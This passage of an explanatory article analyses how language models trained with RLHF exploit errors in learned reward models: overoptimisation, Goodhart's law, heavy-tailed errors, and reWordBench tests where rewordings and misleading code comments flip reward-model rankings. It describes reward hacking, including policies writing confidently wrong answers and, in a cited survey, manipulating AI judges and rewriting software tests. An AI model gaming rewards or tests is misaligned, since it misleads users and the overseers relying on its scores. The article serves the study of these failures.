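# Optimising Language Models Against Unstable Reward Models in RLHF

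## Training a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. The language model is then trained to write responses that score highly.

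Training a language model against a learned reward works. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, and labellers preferred the output of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original with 175 billion. The method's weak point is the reward score, which comes from another trained network. The score can change for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the use of a synonym, the random seed used to train the reward model, or a resemblance to a familiar style. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves quality.

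### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT using a procedure that later work largely kept. Supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts, trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Preference data consist of such pairs, each labelled with the preferred response. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model's score was the only judgement of the responses.

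Engineers build a reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the same construction as normal practice three years after InstructGPT.

The number gets its meaning from an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it sets the probability of that preference at

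$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A real pair shows how this works. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take one from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's reply.

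Suppose a reward model gives GPT-4's reply a score of 1.5 and the other reply 0 (the scores are invented). Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model assigns the observed preference a probability of 82 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and the update would raise the preferred reply's score relative to the other much more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

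The label does not record why the person preferred GPT-4's reply, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more careful. The reward model can learn which of these qualities earned the preference only from other pairs, in which the more accurate reply is not also the longer, more polite or more careful one. If such pairs are rare, the model may learn to reward length or tone as easily as accuracy.

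The labels are noisy as well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. Their reward models were 72.4 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of labellers who had supplied training data, and 69.6 per cent accurate for new labellers. Much of the remaining error is probably human disagreement, which no reward model could remove. People can also agree on a wrong answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The reward model's score is therefore a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is the quality that people actually want and usually cannot observe directly.

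### The objective and three ways to pursue it

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training, the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The obvious aim would be to make the policy's average score as high as possible. With an imperfect reward model that goes wrong, because the policy can drift away from sensible text and collect its score from the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for drifting:

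$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to guard against *overoptimisation*, which means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising or falls. Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law,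 which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score. Suppose the reference policy produces two equally good responses equally often, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.5 higher. With β at 0.25, the ideal policy produces that response $e^{2}$ times as often as the other, or about 7.4 times. Strengthening the penalty by raising β shrinks this factor, but it shrinks the effect of deserved score differences in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* identifies a narrower search for better responses as a drawback of the penalty.

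A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute this ideal policy, so algorithms approach it in steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them, while another network, the value model, estimates the expected score from each point in the text. The update then makes tokens more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method with a clipped objective, which offers no further gain once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. The clip limits each update relative to the previous version of the policy, but many clipped updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total change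 from the reference policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model to save memory. The saving is large because the value model is typically as big as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 3, the training weight is +1.73 for the best response and −0.58 for each of the others.

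That division matters for unstable rewards because it can amplify tiny differences in score. Suppose four responses of equal quality score 1, 1, 1 and 1.02 because the last contains a phrase the reward model scores slightly higher. They produce exactly the same pushes, +1.73 for the last response and −0.58 for each of the others. The formula guarantees this result but doesn't show how often this does harm in practice. The side effect is well known. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose scores barely differ.

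Best-of-n applies the same pressure without training. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A mistakenly high score can't affect which response the user sees when n is 1, but when n is 100 it can put a worse response ahead of the other 99. Liu and colleagues warn that larger n can therefore worsen *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high proxy reward through errors in the reward rather than through better responses.

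Researchers often use best-of-n to see which responses a reward model scores highly, because it takes little compute. But it is an imperfect substitute for training. Lambert notes that it stays much closer to the reference policy than PPO does. The two methods can also give different results about which reward model is better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but can produce a worse policy in RLHF than a less accurate one. This is partly because scores that are close together provide little signal for policy training.

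### Four forms of reward volatility

*Reward volatility* means changes in the score for reasons unrelated to quality. The reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same score every time. The instability appears when someone changes something that should not affect the score, and the score changes anyway.

*Brittleness* is a form of volatility in which a reward model's score changes with a reply's wording, even when the facts stay the same. If someone rephrases GPT-4's reply about South Africa, keeping every fact, and its score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers it to "Jacob Zuma" drops from 82 to 38 per cent, which reverses the ranking.

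The random seed also affects what a reward model learns. It sets the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples, neither of which carries information about what people want. Two reward models that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate on familiar comparisons and still disagree on unfamiliar text, which is called *underspecification*. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models with three seeds and reported their accuracy to within one percentage point, but accuracy figures don't show whether those models would agree about a kind of response that none of them had seen.

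As training changes the policy, it writes text that is rare or absent in the preference data, and the reward model has to score it anyway. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data, for example, came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO. Liu and colleagues show formally that predicting well on the distribution that produced the training data does not guarantee predicting well on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. This problem is called *distribution shift*, and here the training procedure itself causes it. Developers can have labellers compare fresh responses and then refit the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent, but each new round of training changes the policy again.

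The last form arises when developers add several weighted rewards together, for instance one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. With equal weights, the second answer wins by 1.25 to 1. Giving helpfulness 70 per cent of the weight reverses the result, and the first wins by 1.4 to 1.15. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, reports that trained policies are sensitive to the mixture of data when several rewards are used, and argues that optimising a faulty reward can make a policy jump abruptly to a different style of behaviour. Its evidence on mixtures comes from rewards that a program checks, so it is at most suggestive for mixtures of learned scores.

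Stable bias is a different problem from volatility, but a reward model can have both. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to every long answer, whatever the seed or wording, while a stock opening phrase gains 0.8 under one seed and loses 0.6 under another. Averaging the reward models from the two seeds cuts the effect of the phrase to 0.1 but leaves the length bonus at 0.5. A remedy can therefore reduce volatility without reducing bias, and an experiment that reports only a drop in reward hacking may not show which of the two it reduced.

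### Style without substance

A volatile or biased reward model can favour an answer's style over its content. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. A plain answer is "No, 91 is 7 times 13." A polished one is "Great question! To test whether 91 is prime, we check it against the small primes. It is odd, its digits do not add up to a multiple of 3, and it does not end in 0 or 5. Therefore 91 is prime." The polished answer has a friendly opening, the layout of a proof and a firm conclusion. Every step is true except the last, which does not follow because the answer omits the check for divisibility by 7.

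If the reward model scores polished answers higher, training makes the policy more likely to write them. This is *stylistic mimicry* when the policy gains reward by imitating the style of highly rated or familiar text without its substance, so the term does not cover polished answers that are correct.

The fault may lie with the reward model or with the labellers. If labellers preferred the plain answer and the reward model scored the polished one higher, the error is in the reward model. If labellers preferred the polished answer because they were hurried, the reward model has learned their mistake, and training it to predict their choices more accurately would only reproduce that mistake more closely. Casper and colleagues regard this kind of human error as a fundamental limit of RLHF, because people can rate a model more highly for sounding confident even when it is wrong.

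A question like the one about 91 no longer needs a learned reward, because a short program can check the answer. By 2026, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which programs or other external tools do the scoring, had become a prominent method for mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues see it as a complement to RLHF, since no program can check whether an answer was helpful or struck the right tone. Lambert observes that many developers working with verifiable rewards switch off the KL penalty entirely. Doing the same with a learned reward seems rash, because its scores contain far more errors for the language model to exploit.

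The argument that unstable rewards do real damage, and that developers can limit it, depends on four claims. The first is that the reward model errs on responses the policy could plausibly write. The second is that the policy encounters those errors during training and shifts towards them. The third is that its behaviour then changes in ways that people would object to if they noticed. The fourth is that some remedy reduces the damage without losing the benefits of RLHF. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, a reward model may badly misjudge a paraphrase that no policy would produce, and a policy may pick up a rewarded habit that does not harm its users.

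## Why optimisation magnifies reward errors, in theory

The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so it makes the same errors throughout. These errors do not average out, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

Two invented reward models show the difference between random and systematic errors. One tosses a coin for each response and adds 0.5 to the score for heads or subtracts 0.5 for tails. The other adds 0.5 to the score of any response that opens with "Great question!" Over 10,000 responses, the coin tosses typically average out to within about 0.005 of zero, and no way of writing makes heads more likely. The bonus for the opening is still 0.5 after 10,000 responses, and the policy can get it every time by adding those two words.

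The mathematics of training makes the same point. Write the score as $r = q + e$, quality plus error. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, try to move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected score, and that direction has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] \;=\; \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[q(y)] \;+\; \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[e(y)].$$

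The last term is zero if the error is random and independent of the text. In RLHF, the error depends on the text, so the last term points towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the update has no way to separate this term from the other one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models RLHF as a process in which the reward depends only on the finished text.

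Some repeated errors are much easier for a policy to learn than others. A policy seldom writes the same long answer twice, so training reinforces an error far more often when it is attached to something that thousands of responses share, such as their length or opening, than when it is attached to one exact string of words. Best-of-n doesn't need a shared feature, because it keeps whichever response scored highest, even if that score is wrong.

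### The ideal policy for a flawed reward

At the ideal policy $\pi^*$, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Reward and β enter this formula only as the ratio $r(y)/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

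*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of the formula applied to a flawed reward. A prompt has three possible responses, and the quality of each is the probability that it is acceptable. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature, which is favoured in the preference data but does not make a response acceptable.

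| Response | Reference probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model looks good on the reference policy's output. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.88, and it correctly ranks about 92 per cent of pairs of different responses drawn from that policy. Its mistakes all involve C, the worst response, to which it gives the highest score.

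Gans shows that as the penalty approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only C, and average quality falls to 0.4. Putting his numbers into the formula shows how the policy's output and average quality change as the penalty shrinks.

| Penalty weight β | Share of A, B, C (%) | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49, 49, 2 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77, 19, 4 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
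| 0.04 | 91, 3, 6 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | 31, 0, 69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), optimisation helps, because it mostly shifts probability from B to A, which the reward model ranks correctly, and C remains rare. At β = 0.04, average quality is close to its peak. B has almost disappeared by then, so any further gain in reward must come from replacing A with C. The reward gap between A and C is only 0.02, but at β = 0.005 it multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^4$, or about 55. Average quality drops below that of the untrained policy once β is under roughly 0.008, while average reward keeps rising as β falls across the table.

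Gans also proves that if the reward equals quality exactly, optimisation never lowers average quality at any penalty, so the harm in the example comes entirely from the error. His general result explains why rare errors do so much damage. The extra weight a flawed reward gives to responses of a given quality depends on the average of an exponential of their spurious scores, and a few extreme scores dominate that average as β shrinks.

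### Goodhart's law and its forms

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy, in which Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it the next year, but attempts to formalise it mathematically are recent. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied those to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

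*Regressional* Goodhart happens when the proxy is quality plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. A coach who selects strongly for height gets good players, but not as good as one would expect from their height.

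*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the preference data, where few exceeded 300 words. A reward model trained on this data can learn to score longer answers higher, and its score for a 3,000-word answer can then be badly wrong. In RLHF, distribution shift causes this failure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a push into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. Response C is a small-scale example. Only about 4 per cent of random pairs from the reference policy would include it, so an error in its score adds very little to the reward model's training loss.

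In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but increasing the proxy does not increase the goal. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be long because adding information makes an answer longer. Extra words alone do not make an answer more informative, but a reward model that has learned to use length will still give the longer answer a higher score.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Four years later, the survey by Wang and colleagues lists manipulating AI judges and rewriting software tests as typical patterns. The other three mechanisms don't require the policy to game the measure deliberately. In Gans's example, the policy ends up writing the worst response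 without any planning.

### How much quality does noise cost?

Regressional Goodhart has an exact formula in a simple case. Let quality $X$ and error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, and let the proxy reward be $\hat X = X + Z$. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

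The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half, so on average half of an unusually high score comes from error.

Now apply this to best-of-16. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so a perfect reward model would deliver a response of quality 1.77. The flawed scores have variance 2, which stretches the expected top score by √2 to 2.50. Half of that is error, and the chosen response has an expected quality of 1.25. The score therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of two, and the user gets about 70 per cent of what a perfect reward model would have given. More sampling makes up the difference: with the flawed reward model, quality reaches 1.77 at about n = 100. (The section on ensembles repeats the calculation with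 several reward models.)

A recent result suggests that this picture is less of a toy than it looks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat RLHF as a choice among independent normal draws, guided by a limited number $M$ of pairwise comparisons. They prove that the expected gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

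where σ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy and $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84, so if comparisons are plentiful the ceiling is 1.92, not far above the 1.77 of a perfect reward model.

The bound has two practical consequences. First, a policy gains nothing more by moving further than the comparisons can support, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Second, more data raises the ceiling slowly. With $p$ at 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 10 per cent. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this form fits their simulations closely, which is good evidence for the shape of the gains in that setup but does not show that the errors of any particular reward model are independent or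 normal.

### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

The fraction in the regressional formula is positive however noisy the reward model is. If the error's variance were 9 instead of 1, each extra point of score would still bring a tenth of a point of quality. Harder selection on the score would then raise quality slowly, while the score overstated quality by a growing amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, true reward could only increase with proxy reward. In their simulations, true reward rises and then falls, so there must be another effect as well.

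If quality and error are jointly normal, a correlation between them cannot explain why quality rises and then falls during optimisation. Expected quality is then a linear function of score, and correlation only changes the slope. A strong enough negative correlation makes the slope negative, but then optimisation would reduce expected quality from the first step. A rise followed by a fall requires a nonlinear relation, as in Gans's example, where higher scores go with better responses until the very top.

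Extremal Goodhart can make the line curve, and Gao and colleagues expected it to explain most of the decline they saw. A trade-off can have the same effect. Suppose answers are limited to 200 words and the reward model gives higher scores for both facts and reassurance. At first the policy can make room for more of both by cutting filler. After that, each added sentence of reassurance displaces a fact, and if the reward model gives slightly too much weight to reassurance, the score keeps rising while the answer gets worse.

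The survey by Wang and colleagues argues more broadly that a single score compresses many qualities and so gives the same value to very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. This compression can't by itself explain why optimisation magnifies reward errors, because under the exponential formula two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy. The policy shifts towards the fabricated proof only if that proof scores higher than the valid one or is easier to learn. The survey's explanation therefore depends heavily on its further claim that high scores are easier to reach where the score misses such differences.

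### Errors with heavy tails

The line can also bend when the error is independent of quality, if extreme errors occur more often. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and its extreme values are usually rare enough to ignore. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a very large error rather than from unusually high quality.

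Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty gives no protection here. To illustrate, suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The reference policy then scores above 1,000 once in a million responses. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 20 at a KL divergence of about 0.08, a small fraction of what best-of-16 uses. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed instead, raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000.

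A policy can therefore gain arbitrarily high reward while remaining almost identical to the reference policy, with almost no change in average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is slightly misleading because average quality in the theorem ends up no better than before training, but not necessarily worse. If one keeps only responses that score above some threshold, average quality rises and then falls back to its starting level as the threshold increases, because a moderate threshold selects partly for quality while an extreme one selects for rare, large errors. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent, quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper bound.

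El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail determines the outcome. They prove that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

Best-of-n is less exposed to rare, extreme reward errors because it can multiply the probability of a response by at most n. With n at 16, a one-in-a-million response becomes at most a 16-in-a-million response. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

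Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores and found little worth exploiting. Using the best string one time in a hundred would have added less than 0.03 to the average score at a KL divergence of 13.

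That counts against heavy tails as the usual cause of overoptimisation, though not decisively. The test covers two fairly small reward models, and it measures scores, whereas the theorem is about errors. The guarantee for light tails also assumes that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. Developers can remove the danger from heavy tails by bounding the reward, but this would not help in Gans's example, where every reward already lies between 0.48 and 0.64.

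### Accuracy and the speed of learning

It would be natural to conclude that developers should simply pick the most accurate reward model. Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, ignores how far apart the scores are, and a policy learns from the distances. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* captures this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt:

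$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

If a policy's usual responses score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the updates barely change the policy, even if the responses are ranked perfectly, because each score is so close to the average. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit on training time tenfold. The theorem assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the standard objective, so it does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

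Two further theorems, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, show that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly training raises true quality. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response that the policy already sometimes writes. Because the variance depends on which responses a policy tends to produce, a reward model that works better than another for one policy can work worse for a different policy.

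The experiments support this. In them, Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, was trained with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. One set of scores was the true reward with the gaps between scores shrunk, so that it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on these scores raised true reward considerably more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked just 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward directly.

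After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These coefficients come from only a handful of reward models, one of which had its rewards deliberately compressed, so the negative correlation may not hold generally. The advantage faded with longer training, as true reward under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could decline. Accuracy therefore still matters for the final result, even where it poorly predicts how fast true reward rises at first.

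Reward variance is different from reward volatility. Variance measures how much scores differ between responses, which may reflect differences in quality. Volatility is a change in score without a change in quality. A reward model that gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four responses of steadily rising quality has substantial variance but need not be volatile. Another model might score all four within 0.01 of each other and reorder them whenever someone replaces a word with a synonym. That model is volatile despite having very little variance.

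Errors also add to variance, however. In the best-of-16 calculation, the error raised the variance of the scores from 1 to 2, and none of the increase reflected quality. A developer who picked reward models by variance alone would therefore risk picking noisy ones. In one experiment in the same paper, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to true reward.

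All these results take the reward model's errors as given. Gans chose the spurious scores himself, and the regressional formula assumes a normal error. Kwa and colleagues could not settle from theory whether the tails are heavy, so they measured them. The exponential formula gives the same answer whether response C is a padded essay or a confident falsehood. Only scoring actual text can show which errors real reward models make and how large they are compared with real differences in quality.

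## Tests of reward models on reworded inputs

A rewording test needs a prompt with two responses, one clearly better than the other. The tester rewrites the text without changing which response is better, then checks whether the reward model still gives that response the higher score. A reward model that reverses its ranking is brittle. In one example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one names three animals. A paraphrase changes the better response to "Shark and dolphin" and rewords the worse one without changing its meaning.

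### Twenty-eight transformations

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard collection of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Some transformations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or turning the prompt into a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, speech transcription and repeated translation into Spanish and back. Each of the rest applies to a single subject, with changes such as altering the layout of a mathematical answer or the comments in a program.

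They compared rankings rather than raw scores because few rewordings are perfectly neutral. An answer surrounded by stray quotation marks looks careless and may deserve a lower score. But if both responses have the same stray quotation marks, both scores should fall by about the same amount, and the better response should still rank higher.

The ten models in the test were among the highest-ranked on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which give each response a numerical score. The other three were generative, meaning that a language model reads two responses and names the better one.

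In the mathematics problems in RewardBench, every better response puts its final answer in a typeset box and every worse response puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model could pick the better response by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, the largest fall among the ten models. The average fall was about 10 points, and InternLM2-20B did slightly better after the swap. The models can't have relied on format alone, because a model that did would have ranked every pair wrongly after the swap.

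Ordinary paraphrases written by Llama-3-70B lowered the same Skywork model's accuracy from 91 to 75 per cent and InternLM2-20B's from 88 to 80. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered no model's accuracy by more than two points. Replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a reader would hardly notice, lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy from 88 to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing.

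The worst results came from code. Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the faulty one, which does not affect how either program runs. Eight of the ten models then ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and one ranked only 10 per cent correctly. These comments were designed to mislead, and most models did well when both programs carried the comment "bad". The cipher results are harder to interpret. One model's accuracy fell from 92 to 19 per cent when each letter of the prompt was moved two places along the alphabet, but the model may have been unable to read the question.

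The classifier that was most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so leaderboard position is weak evidence of robustness. Some transformations left the rankings intact but changed the raw scores drastically. These changes could disturb policy training without showing up in ranking accuracy.

### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They took a dataset in which people had rated single responses, had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response, and trained a reward model to minimise

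$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and α, normally 10, sets the weight on consistency. Suppose a response has a rating of 3, and the reward model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase 2.6. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so training mostly works to close the gap between the two versions. Treating the paraphrase as an extra training example with the same rating would give a total loss of only 0.20. That simpler method helped too, but less.

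| Part of RewardBench | Standard: original | Standard: reworded | Drop | Consistency-trained: original | Consistency-trained: reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

All figures are percentages or percentage points. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between responses, consistency training cuts the drop in accuracy on reworded text by about half. More than half of that reduction comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original text, while accuracy on the reworded text rises by 3.6 points. On Safety, the consistency-trained model is less accurate on both the original and the reworded text. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure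 on its own, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would show no drop but couldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues give more weight to accuracy on reworded inputs, because memorising a benchmark's quirks can inflate accuracy on the original ones. By that standard, the method helps in every category except Safety. On Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrases barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), even though the model had trained on paraphrases. Nearly all of the gain came from other transformations.

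The more important test is whether a steadier reward model leads to better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a language model on the picks. Responses obtained with the consistency-trained reward model won up to 59 per cent of comparisons. Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases, judged the comparisons, and no people checked its verdicts. To rule out a bias towards long answers, they repeated the comparison on responses of nearly equal length. The win rates were 58, 57 and 52 per cent in three settings with 100 to 250 comparisons each. The first two suggest a modest benefit, but the third is too close to an even split to count as a gain.

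### Searching for wordings that reverse a ranking

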